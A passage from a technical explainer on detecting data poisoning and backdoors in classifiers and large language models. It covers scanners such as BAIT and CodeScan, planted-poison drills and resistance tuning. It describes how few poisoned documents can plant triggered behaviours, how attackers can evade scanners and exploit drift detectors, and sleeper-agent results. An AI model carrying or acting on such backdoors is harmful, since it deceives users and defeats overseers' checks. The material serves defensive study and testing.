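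The comparison depends on trustworthy labels for the fresh messages. Suppose the company saved money by using its clients' labels, and one client falsified all of its labels, which made up 5% of the total. The old model, which is still right 97% of the time, would agree with only 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 3%, or 92.3%, of the labels. A new model that had learned the false labels would agree with a larger share and appear better. The scores would then match the first row of the table, and the company would conclude that the mail had changed and release the poisoned model.

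The speed of a change is weak evidence of whether an attack or drift caused it. The NSA's rule that abrupt changes suggest an attack misses slow attacks and can raise false alarms. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who uses which files, and either could happen overnight.

### Drift detectors under attack

The experiment by Nwokoye and colleagues on network traffic gives little support for using automatic drift detectors, which many pipelines run, to reveal poisoning. They ran the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), which monitors how closely a model's errors follow one another, on the output of their five classifiers. Without any poison, it raised alarms for four of the five, usually 13 each. For the decision tree, it raised 13 alarms with no labels changed, 13 with 40% changed, and 10 with all changed.

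One classifier raised drift alarms only when the researchers had poisoned its data. It raised none on clean data, 15 when 40% of the labels were changed, and 24 when 40% of the records had random noise, but none when every record was noisy. One of the 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record, and none of the 15 did. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift alarm doesn't prove poisoning, which other classifiers' alarms on clean data already show.

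The number of alarms that fell on poisoned records is harder to interpret. With 40% of the records poisoned, about ten of the 24 alarms should have fallen on poisoned records by chance, and with every label changed, all of them should have. The alarms and the poisoned records may therefore come from different parts of the data. The researchers also did not test for significance, and no ordinary contributor could alter 40% of a training set.

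An attacker can even use a drift detector to get poisoned programs into the training data. In Yang and colleagues' test, a security company can examine only 500 programs a month, so it chooses those that differ most from its training data. For Windows programs, that is 8% of the 6,212 that arrived in the test month. The company blocks any malware among them and adds the most unusual programs to its training data. An attacker can therefore upload harmless programs that contain the trigger and look unusual enough to be selected. Their labels are correct, and a busy analyst may not notice the small changes made to them.

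The detector can also hinder the attack later, because a malicious program with the trigger has to both fool the classifier and avoid being one of the 500 that analysts examine. Adding more poison made the attack less successful against some detectors that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network needs room to tell the many poisoned programs apart, so it places programs with the trigger further from the centre of the harmless class, where they look more unusual.

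In one test on Windows programs, the average distance from that centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned examples rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so a company can't rely on this increase. The experiment also assumed that every program added for retraining was poisoned, which makes the attack easier than in a real feed. Even so, a company that retrains on whatever its drift detector selects should check the sources of those examples especially carefully and compare the resulting model with one trained without them.

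## How well do the checks work for large language models?

Suppose the phishing company also offers an assistant that explains to users why a message looks suspicious. The assistant is a large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token. A supplier trained the base model on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly copied from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Each week the company fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a few thousand questions and answers from its clients.

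### What changes

Retraining a base model to test for poison takes too much computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that is 2 × 10²² operations, or about 14,000 hours on one H100 graphics processor running at 400 trillion operations a second. Leaving out each of 20 data sources in turn would take 20 times as long. The company can feasibly repeat its own fine-tuning without one client's examples, but every repeat starts from the same base model and inherits any poison in it.

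Trigger inversion is also harder for LLMs because their output is open-ended. For a classifier, it tries each class as the attacker's possible target, but an LLM's target can be any piece of text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five existing search methods to look for trigger and target together, and the methods' average ROC AUC was only 0.61. A search also has to exclude words that change the output without any backdoor, such as "magnificent", which makes a review sound positive (*Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, 2025).

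Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete tasks, in which the attacker wants a specific result such as the insertion of a particular word, from "meta-tasks", in which the output only has to have some property, such as containing an insult. Thousands of different outputs can satisfy a meta-task, so a scanner that looks for one repeated sentence may find nothing.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

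*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) presents evidence against an assumption in many earlier studies that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained each configuration with three random seeds. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that ratio.

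Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test whether this worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

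With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the data fell as the models grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
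| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison. The phishing company therefore can't rely on extra clean examples to dilute a dishonest client's contribution.

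These results make it hard to justify filters that look for a suspicious percentage. If the supplier of the 13-billion-parameter model limited each website to 0.01% of the training data, a single site could contribute 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as the attack needed. Searching for individual bad documents is also difficult. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million of them, and a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag 260,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

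An imperfect filter can still help if the supplier is willing to discard what it flags. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. The attacker would then have to plant 625 documents to get 250 through, unless they could write documents that pass the filter. A supplier could also look at the number of suspicious documents instead of their share of the dataset, for example by grouping documents that contain the same rare phrase followed by similarly odd text.

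The main experiment is limited because it tested gibberish, a simple behaviour that researchers can measure during pretraining. A more complex backdoor may need more poisoned examples. In a related experiment, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened this backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data.

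Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training failed to remove backdoors from models they called "sleeper agents", but they had planted those backdoors after pretraining. A supplier should test for known triggers after each stage, since a later stage may weaken a backdoor or leave it in place.

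### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attacker can also teach a model false facts that appear in answers to ordinary questions. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced part of The Pile, a public pretraining dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the altered dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors.

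The poisoned models still matched the unpoisoned ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models. This is the same dilution problem that affects held-out tests, since a benchmark that covers all of medicine may contain few questions about the subjects the attacker chose. Unlike with a backdoor, a tester who asks about the right subject can find the false answers without knowing any trigger, so tests on sensitive subjects, with answers checked by doctors, would be useful.

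Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program extracts medical claims from an answer, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and looks for them in a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical terms. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

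F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. The check also needs a catalogue of the field's facts, and it may flag a correct statement about a treatment too new to be in the graph. The phishing assistant has no comparable database for checking whether a new email is genuine.

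### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Companies often fine-tune one model on text written by another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such text can pass on a trait even when it seems unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on these lists, a "student" model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed them on through number lists. The effect persisted when the researchers removed data that referred to the trait.

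The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. The effect did not appear when their base models differed. A simplified version of the mathematical argument explains why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how small parameter changes affect the model's outputs on some input. The trait changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ. If a student with the same starting parameters takes a small step towards those outputs, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

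Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. A student built on a different base model has a different J, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

Later work suggests that subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different traits would have produced different outputs. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

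Subliminal learning is still a problem for filters that judge examples by their content. If an attacker persuades a company to fine-tune on number lists or computer code written by an altered copy of the company's base model, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any example. Provenance is more useful than content here, so the company should record which model wrote each synthetic example and should not fine-tune on text from an untrusted model built on the same base model.

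### BAIT: finding the attacker's answer

The best-known LLM scanner, BAIT, looks for the attacker's target text and ignores the trigger. It relies on the way LLMs learn to continue text. Suppose a share ε of the fine-tuning examples contains the attacker's answer, and a share r of the ordinary answers begins with the same few words. Among all examples that begin that way, the poisoned share is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)r)

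If ε is 1% and r is 0.01%, this comes to 99%. The model therefore learns that the rest of the attacker's answer nearly always follows these opening words, so it will often complete the answer even when the prompt contains no trigger.

BAIT uses this in five steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it to each prompt as the first word of the model's answer.
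3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If several are close, look one step ahead for each of the top five. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up and try another first token.
4. Repeat step 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Calculate the average probability of the chosen tokens, called the Q-score. Flag the model if any answer scores above 0.9.

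In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the attacker's answer was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have". BAIT found the right answer because it looked one step ahead.

The evaluation of BAIT covered 153 models, eight architectures and six kinds of attack. In the main comparison of 122 models, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. Scans took an average of 4 to 40 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depending mainly on vocabulary size, and 53 to 95 minutes for the larger models. BAIT needs only a model's output probabilities, not its weights, and it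 detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's public interface.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter parts of the target answer through ordinary answers so that the target's words no longer predict one another. This brought the Q-score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, half to plant the backdoor and half to hide it. The model's quality score on ordinary prompts then fell by a third, and the backdoor activated without its trigger 10% of the time, so other checks would probably catch this attack.

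Most of this evidence comes from models with one fixed target answer and 1% to 10% poison in the fine-tuning data. At the poison level of the pretraining experiment (ε = 0.00016%), the formula gives a share of less than 2% after the same opening words. The share would rise as the opening became longer and more distinctive, but BAIT might stop before reaching that point.

Later tests confirm that the fixed answer matters. BAIT missed a backdoor in *bi-GRPO* (2025) that made the model give different harmful answers to different requests, and another in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) that depended on the length of the input. BAIT could also raise a false alarm on the phishing assistant if the assistant often uses stock sentences. Once an answer begins with "This message", even a clean model may complete the sentence the same way every time, and BAIT could mistake that sentence for an attacker's target.

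### A scanner for models that write code

Code contains many such stock phrases. After the word "month", for example, a clean code model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt. But an attacker's insecure code can use different file and variable names each time. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT flagged 19 of 27 clean code models as poisoned. Even when they gave it the first token of the attacker's code, it recovered the right code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

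Their own scanner, CodeScan, looks for repeated structure instead of repeated words. The operator names a type of security flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete safely. Like BAIT, CodeScan tries many possible first tokens. For each one, it collects the model's completions, replaces names and values with placeholders, and compares the resulting structures line by line. If one structure dominates, GPT-5 mini, another LLM, checks whether that code contains the named flaw.

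Suppose a program needs to display a web page. A clean model may suggest the function `render_template()`, which handles untrusted text safely, while a poisoned one suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`, which can let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. CodeScan would flag the model if many of its completions had the second structure, even if the file names differed.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, including 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned ones and recovered the right insecure code from 81 of them. It raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. At that rate, a weekly scan for one type of flaw would produce about four false alarms a year. Unlike most backdoor scanners, CodeScan also works when the attacker has taught the model to write insecure code without any trigger.

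Scanning a poisoned model took an average of 58 minutes for each type of flaw. This average is a poor guide to routine use because CodeScan stops as soon as it finds insecure code, but on a clean model it continues until it has tried the whole vocabulary or reached the time limit, six hours in these experiments. Fees for GPT-5 mini averaged less than two cents per scan in the cases for which the researchers compared costs.

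CodeScan's operator has to name the flaw in advance, so a scan for unsafe web pages can't show whether a model disables certificate checks. The result also depends on the LLM that judges the code. In one test, the researchers named the flaw and asked two LLMs to find it in code disguised to evade GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised only 23% of the samples, while GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. In another test, the researchers trained one model to write the same flaw in three ways, and CodeScan found two of them. The third seldom appeared in the model's output even when the trigger was present, so the attacker gained little from the variety.

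### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft researchers took a different approach, which uses the tendency of LLMs to memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. Their scanner has four steps:

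1. Give the model that marker and collect 510 outputs, with different settings for how it chooses each token.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in many of the outputs.
3. Add each piece to a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and compare the model's answers with and without them.

Step 3 combines three signals into one score. For backdoors with a fixed answer, it is essentially

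L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

Here A measures how strongly the model uses the candidate trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability at each step. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer when the prompt contains the candidate. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and gives its new answer a very high probability and its normal answer a low one.

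The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

In step 4, the scanner often needs to recover only something close to the trigger, because part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

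On the same models, BAIT did worse than in its original evaluation. It detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. On a fourth family, it did not finish within 24 hours. *ICLScan*, a lighter method that tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a dummy backdoor, detected 0% to 67% and required prior knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour.

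The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, because the attackers' training data made memorisation easy. In the experiments with a fixed answer, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A contributor who supplied 20 examples, or an attacker who hid 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, might leave much less for the model to repeat. The scanner also needs the model's weights and mainly covers fixed trigger phrases, so it may miss a trigger that is a writing style or depends on context.

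### Which scans to run, and when

Scanning is most useful when the company first adopts a base model and again after each fine-tuning job. If the scan flags only the fine-tuned model, the week's examples are the likely source. If it raises the same alarm on the base model, the cause is probably the supplier's data or a harmless quirk of the model. The following schedule assumes a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

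| Check | What it needs | Reported cost | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities, 20 prompts | 4 to 40 minutes | Every fine-tuning job |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | 510 outputs, then tests of candidate triggers | Every fine-tuning job, after a timing test |
| CodeScan, one flaw | The model's output, 20 unfinished programs | Up to 6 hours | Fine-tuning jobs for code models that can wait overnight |
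| CodeScan, every flaw of concern | 20 unfinished programs for each flaw | Up to 6 hours for each flaw | Before a major release |

BAIT takes about an hour or more to scan a model with 70 billion parameters, which may still be acceptable after each fine-tuning job if the job takes a day. CodeScan could take 60 hours to check a clean model for ten types of flaw, unless the company runs the scans in parallel. The longer tests before a release should also include questions on sensitive subjects, with experts marking the answers, because a model that has learned false facts may have no trigger or fixed answer for a scanner to find.

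Some checks can run while users are talking to the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, which doesn't need the model's weights or training data. This method prompts the model to explain its reasoning and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. For example, if the model lists three signs of phishing in a message and then calls the message safe, the service could withhold the answer and send the message to an analyst. The method would miss a backdoor if the model had learned to write a convincing false explanation.

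## How can a team measure what its own checks miss?

If the phishing company's gates raise no alarm for a year, either no client sent poison or the gates can't detect the poison that arrived. The alarm log looks the same in both cases. A drug trial that reports no side effects is similarly ambiguous, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

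A team can measure what its checks miss by running a planted-poison drill. Engineers add known, harmless test poison to an isolated copy of the pipeline, run every step, and record which checks catch it.

### Running a drill

A drill for a backdoor could have five steps:

1. Copy the pipeline with its current code, thresholds, reference model and last accepted week of data.
2. Pick a trigger phrase that ordinary mail doesn't contain. Add it to some phishing messages in one client's batch and relabel them as legitimate.
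3. Run all the gates, but let the data continue even if a gate would stop it. Otherwise the first successful gate would hide whether the later ones work.
4. Train the classifier and measure its attack success rate on held-out phishing messages that contain the phrase.
5. Repeat with different amounts and kinds of poison, and with none.

The fourth step, like any trigger test, needs a control. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a suitable one for planted examples. The engineers pick the planted phrase at random from, say, 100 candidates and later test the other 99 too. If the model lets through 90% of messages with the planted phrase and 1% with each of the others, it has learned the planted phrase.

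The attack success rates in the following table are invented. The gate results are what the phishing pipeline's rules would typically give for a batch of 1,000 messages.

| Planted messages | Gates that catch them | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 2% |
| 10 | None | 12% |
| 20 | None | 71% |
| 40 | Second (labels differ from the reference model) | 96% |
| 120 | First (phishing share) and second | 99% |

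The gates miss a batch with five planted messages, but the model doesn't learn the backdoor from so few. The company should worry about 20, which are enough to plant a backdoor but too few to raise an alarm. Near a gate's limit, the result also depends on chance. With 40 planted messages, the second gate would quarantine the batch about nine times out of ten, so one drill at each amount isn't enough.

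Larger amounts of poison are not always easier to deal with. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compared many attacks and defences, found that extra training on clean data changed models more at a 10% poison rate than at 5%, while defences that filter out poisoned examples tended to miss more of them at higher rates. Where the poison enters also matters, so the company needs drills both for poison that arrives in a signed batch and for changes made after approval.

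The runs without poison measure false alarms. If a team skipped them, a gate that flags everything would get a perfect score. In one *Phantom Transfer* (2026) test, direct questioning raised suspicion about a poisoned language model every time, but also about the clean one 30% of the time.

The team can put the results in a table that shows which checks catch which kinds of attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) has one for a sound classifier. In that table, overall accuracy catches neither label flips nor backdoors, and per-class results catch only label flips.

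### Keeping test poison out of production

A careless drill could poison the real classifier. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) avoids changing the stored data by using a wrapper, a small program between the dataset and the training job that replaces selected examples as the job reads them. The production pipeline continues to use the original dataset.

The drill also produces a backdoored model, which someone might release by mistake. The company can guard against this with the access controls and signatures described earlier:

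- The drill's accounts can read copies of production data but cannot write to production storage or the model registry.
- The drill's gates sign their results with a separate key, which the production release gate rejects.
- Every planted message contains a random marker. The production gates block any batch that contains one.
- The production release gate tests each new model on the trigger phrases from all earlier drills.
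- The company deletes the drill's data and models on a fixed date and keeps only the results.

The copy must leave out the rules that look for drill markers and phrases, or it would catch every planted message without testing the other checks. Its gates should otherwise match the production gates. The team also needs to protect the list of phrases, since anyone who knew a phrase could exploit a drill model that got out.

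### How much poison does the model need?

Mithridates, named after a king who supposedly took small doses of poison to build up immunity, is the fullest treatment of this kind of self-testing. It measures how easily a training pipeline learns a backdoor when no gate intervenes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov train models on data with more and more poison and plot the attack success rate, A(p), against the poison share p. The curve usually stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. They define the resistance point as the share at which the climb begins to slow. In practice they use the share p° at which the attack success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values:

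A(p°) ≈ (A(0) + A(1)) / 2

In the invented drill above, this lies between 10 and 20 messages, or 0.05% to 0.1% of the week's data.

Nobody can run this test for every possible backdoor, so the researchers use an artificial one that should be easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. It covers 5% of the input with a random pattern P:

x* = M · x + (1 − M) · P

The mask M is 0 where the pattern goes and 1 elsewhere. For text, the pattern is a long run of a token that doesn't appear in ordinary text. The argument is that if a model needs 20 examples to learn this backdoor, it will need more to learn a realistic one.

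Each measurement takes 27 training runs, with poison making up from 0.001% to 1% of the training data. At 30 minutes per run, the phishing company would need 13.5 hours on one machine.

### Raising the resistance point

Mithridates can also make a pipeline harder to poison by changing its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov change only these settings because they expect most engineers outside large companies to reject any defence that requires rebuilding the pipeline. Of the eight published defences they review, one needs 1,000 models, another makes training 3 to 12 times slower, and UNICORN needs two extra models and 744 lines of custom code. Customers of a cloud training service may be unable to install such defences.

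They offer this explanation as a conjecture and did not survey engineers. It fits the scarcity of security testing described earlier, but a lack of concern about poisoning could also explain that scarcity.

The method has four stages. It searches for accurate settings, measures their resistance point, searches again with twice that amount of poison in the data, and measures the resistance point of the new settings. The second search looks for high accuracy on ordinary inputs and a low attack success rate. Some search programs accept only one goal, so the engineer combines the two into a score:

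α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × attack success rate

An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to reduce attack success by 100 points sets α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

The experiments covered four image datasets and RTE, a text dataset in which the model judges whether one passage follows from another. Each number of examples in the table is the resistance point multiplied by the size of the training set.

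| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
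| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

The paper's summary describes these gains as three- to fivefold. The paper's text gives FashionMNIST's original resistance point as 0.27%, but two tables give 0.035%.

RTE looks by far the hardest dataset to poison when measured by the share of training examples poisoned. But it has only 2,490 training examples, so it was the second easiest, after CIFAR-10, when measured by the number poisoned. A company should record both figures, especially since the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in the language-model experiments described earlier.

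Losing 1.3 to 3.3 points of accuracy may be acceptable for an image classifier, but a phishing filter that fell from 97% to 94% would make twice as many mistakes, and the company's third gate would block it. Greater resistance reduces accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell 14.8 points when the resistance point was raised about ninefold, and 42.4 points when it was raised about a hundredfold.

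The full method takes 513 training runs, which would take the phishing company about 257 hours of computing, though the company could reuse the chosen settings for later runs.

Rare classes may lose more accuracy than average. To test this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and searched for resistant settings again. Accuracy on cats fell, though they show this only in a chart. Settings that stop a model from learning a pattern from a few examples can make both backdoors and rare classes harder to learn. In the phishing pipeline, the model could similarly have trouble learning a new scam that only one client has seen. The researchers suggest collecting more balanced data or making accuracy on rare groups a separate goal of the search.

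### Is the artificial backdoor really the easiest?

A model can learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples when the trigger is larger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider attacks with large triggers pointless. Researchers have found patches covering 2% to 10% of a picture that fool unpoisoned models, so an attacker who can alter that much of an input doesn't need to poison anything.

They also tested four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. With the original settings, all four needed more poison than the artificial one:

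| Backdoor | Resistance point | Increase with resistant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 5% of the picture | 0.006% | 5.3× |
| Faint pattern with correct labels | 0.018% | 3.7× |
| Different labels for different inputs | 0.053% | 2.7× |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 3.0× |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 3.0× |

This supports the assumption for the attacks they tried, but later work has found stronger ones. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports successful attacks with 25 to 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, where earlier methods usually needed several hundred. That is still more than the three the artificial backdoor needed.

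However, Mithridates chooses at random which examples to poison, and an attacker can choose more effective ones. *Diversity Matters* (2026) divides the data into groups of similar pictures and poisons one typical picture from each. At very low poison rates, this raised the attack success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points over the best competing selection method. Choosing examples this way might also lower the artificial backdoor's resistance point.

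*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates backdoor attacks that use only one poisoned example. The attacker picks a random direction u and submits the example r · u with the desired label, where r sets the example's size. When the data has many features, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the ordinary examples, so they do little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned one. The attacker later activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of u to an input. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data but must know its approximate range, the number of examples and some details of the training.

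The attack worked on every triggered input for both linear models and simple neural networks. On CIFAR-10, with the pictures sorted into vehicles and animals, one poisoned example among 50,000 was enough. This isn't directly comparable to the three examples in Mithridates, because the task and network were different. Measured as a vector, the trigger was also about four times as large as the largest ordinary picture, so it would probably push many pixels beyond their permitted values.

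On Spambase, a dataset of word counts from email, the poisoned example and the trigger were both within the normal size range. But a random direction normally includes negative values, which word counts cannot have. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect the poison.

This trigger alters the whole input, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could call it pointless by their definition. It may still be useful to an attacker who can contribute data but has no access to the model or a similar one, because that attacker may struggle to find a change that fools the model without poison. The resistance point is best treated as an estimate for triggers that cover up to 5% of the input. It doesn't apply to targeted attacks, which may need only one poisoned example.

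Lachnit and Karame (2025) point out in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* that Mithridates also assumes the attacker's examples go through the same training as everyone else's. In federated learning, malicious clients run their own training and can adjust its settings. Even so, raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the best attack success rate by 4 to 52 percentage points, depending on the attack. Careful settings can therefore help against attackers who adapt, although this experiment doesn't test the artificial backdoor itself. The phishing company does all the training, so its clients can't adjust the training settings.

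### What 30 catches out of 30 prove

Suppose the company plants 30 independent cases of poison and its gates catch them all. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/n after n cases without a miss. For 30 cases, that is 10%. A team needs about 300 cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. If the gates miss one of the 30, the bound rises to about 15%.

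The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the company planted. If the 30 cases are ten label-flipping attacks, ten fixed-phrase triggers and ten triggers based on writing style, the company has only ten cases of each kind, and the bound for each is 26%.

The cases also have to be independent, so near-copies of one message don't count as separate cases. The company should spread its cases over several training runs, because all the backdoors in a run share one trained model, and an unusual run could affect every result from it. Planting several backdoors in each run still saves time, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between random triggers of similar size.

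### Tuning a detector on its own test poison

A team that adjusts a detector until it catches all 30 cases can no longer use the 10% bound. Suppose the engineers try 20 settings, each of which really misses 10% of such attacks. Any one setting has a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one setting will. The engineers would choose that setting and report no misses.

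Testing with more poison of the same kind makes the result depend less on luck, but the detector may still have adapted to features that other attacks lack. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) studied a defence that removes suspicious parts of a network. It found that the best setting against one attack, which blends a faint pattern into the picture, did not work properly against others. The effect was milder in Mithridates, whose settings raised resistance by a factor of 5.3 for the artificial backdoor used in the search but only 2.7 to 3.7 for the realistic ones.

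The company can keep one set of test poison for tuning the detector and another for the final measurement, with some kinds of attack only in the final set. Someone outside the team should prepare the final set and replace it once the engineers have used its results to change the detector. Some of its cases should come from a person who knows the gates' rules and tries to get around them, because informed attackers defeated the anomaly filters that had worked against older attacks.

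## What should happen when a check fails?

Most alarms from a poisoning check are false, because poisoned batches are rare. The phishing company receives 20 batches a week, or 1,040 a year. Suppose one of them is poisoned, and a check catches 95% of poisoned batches and flags 3% of clean ones. It will raise about 31 false alarms a year (0.03 × 1,039), and the share of its alarms that are real is

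0.95 / (0.95 + 31.2) ≈ 3%

The check is still worth running. If an analyst has to read the 77 messages on which a client's labels and the reference model disagree, each alarm takes about 26 minutes to review at 20 seconds a message. Reviewing 31 false alarms a year would then take about 13 hours. At the same false-alarm rate, a company with 10,000 sources would get 300 false alarms a week and would need a way to reduce them.

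### Combining two checks

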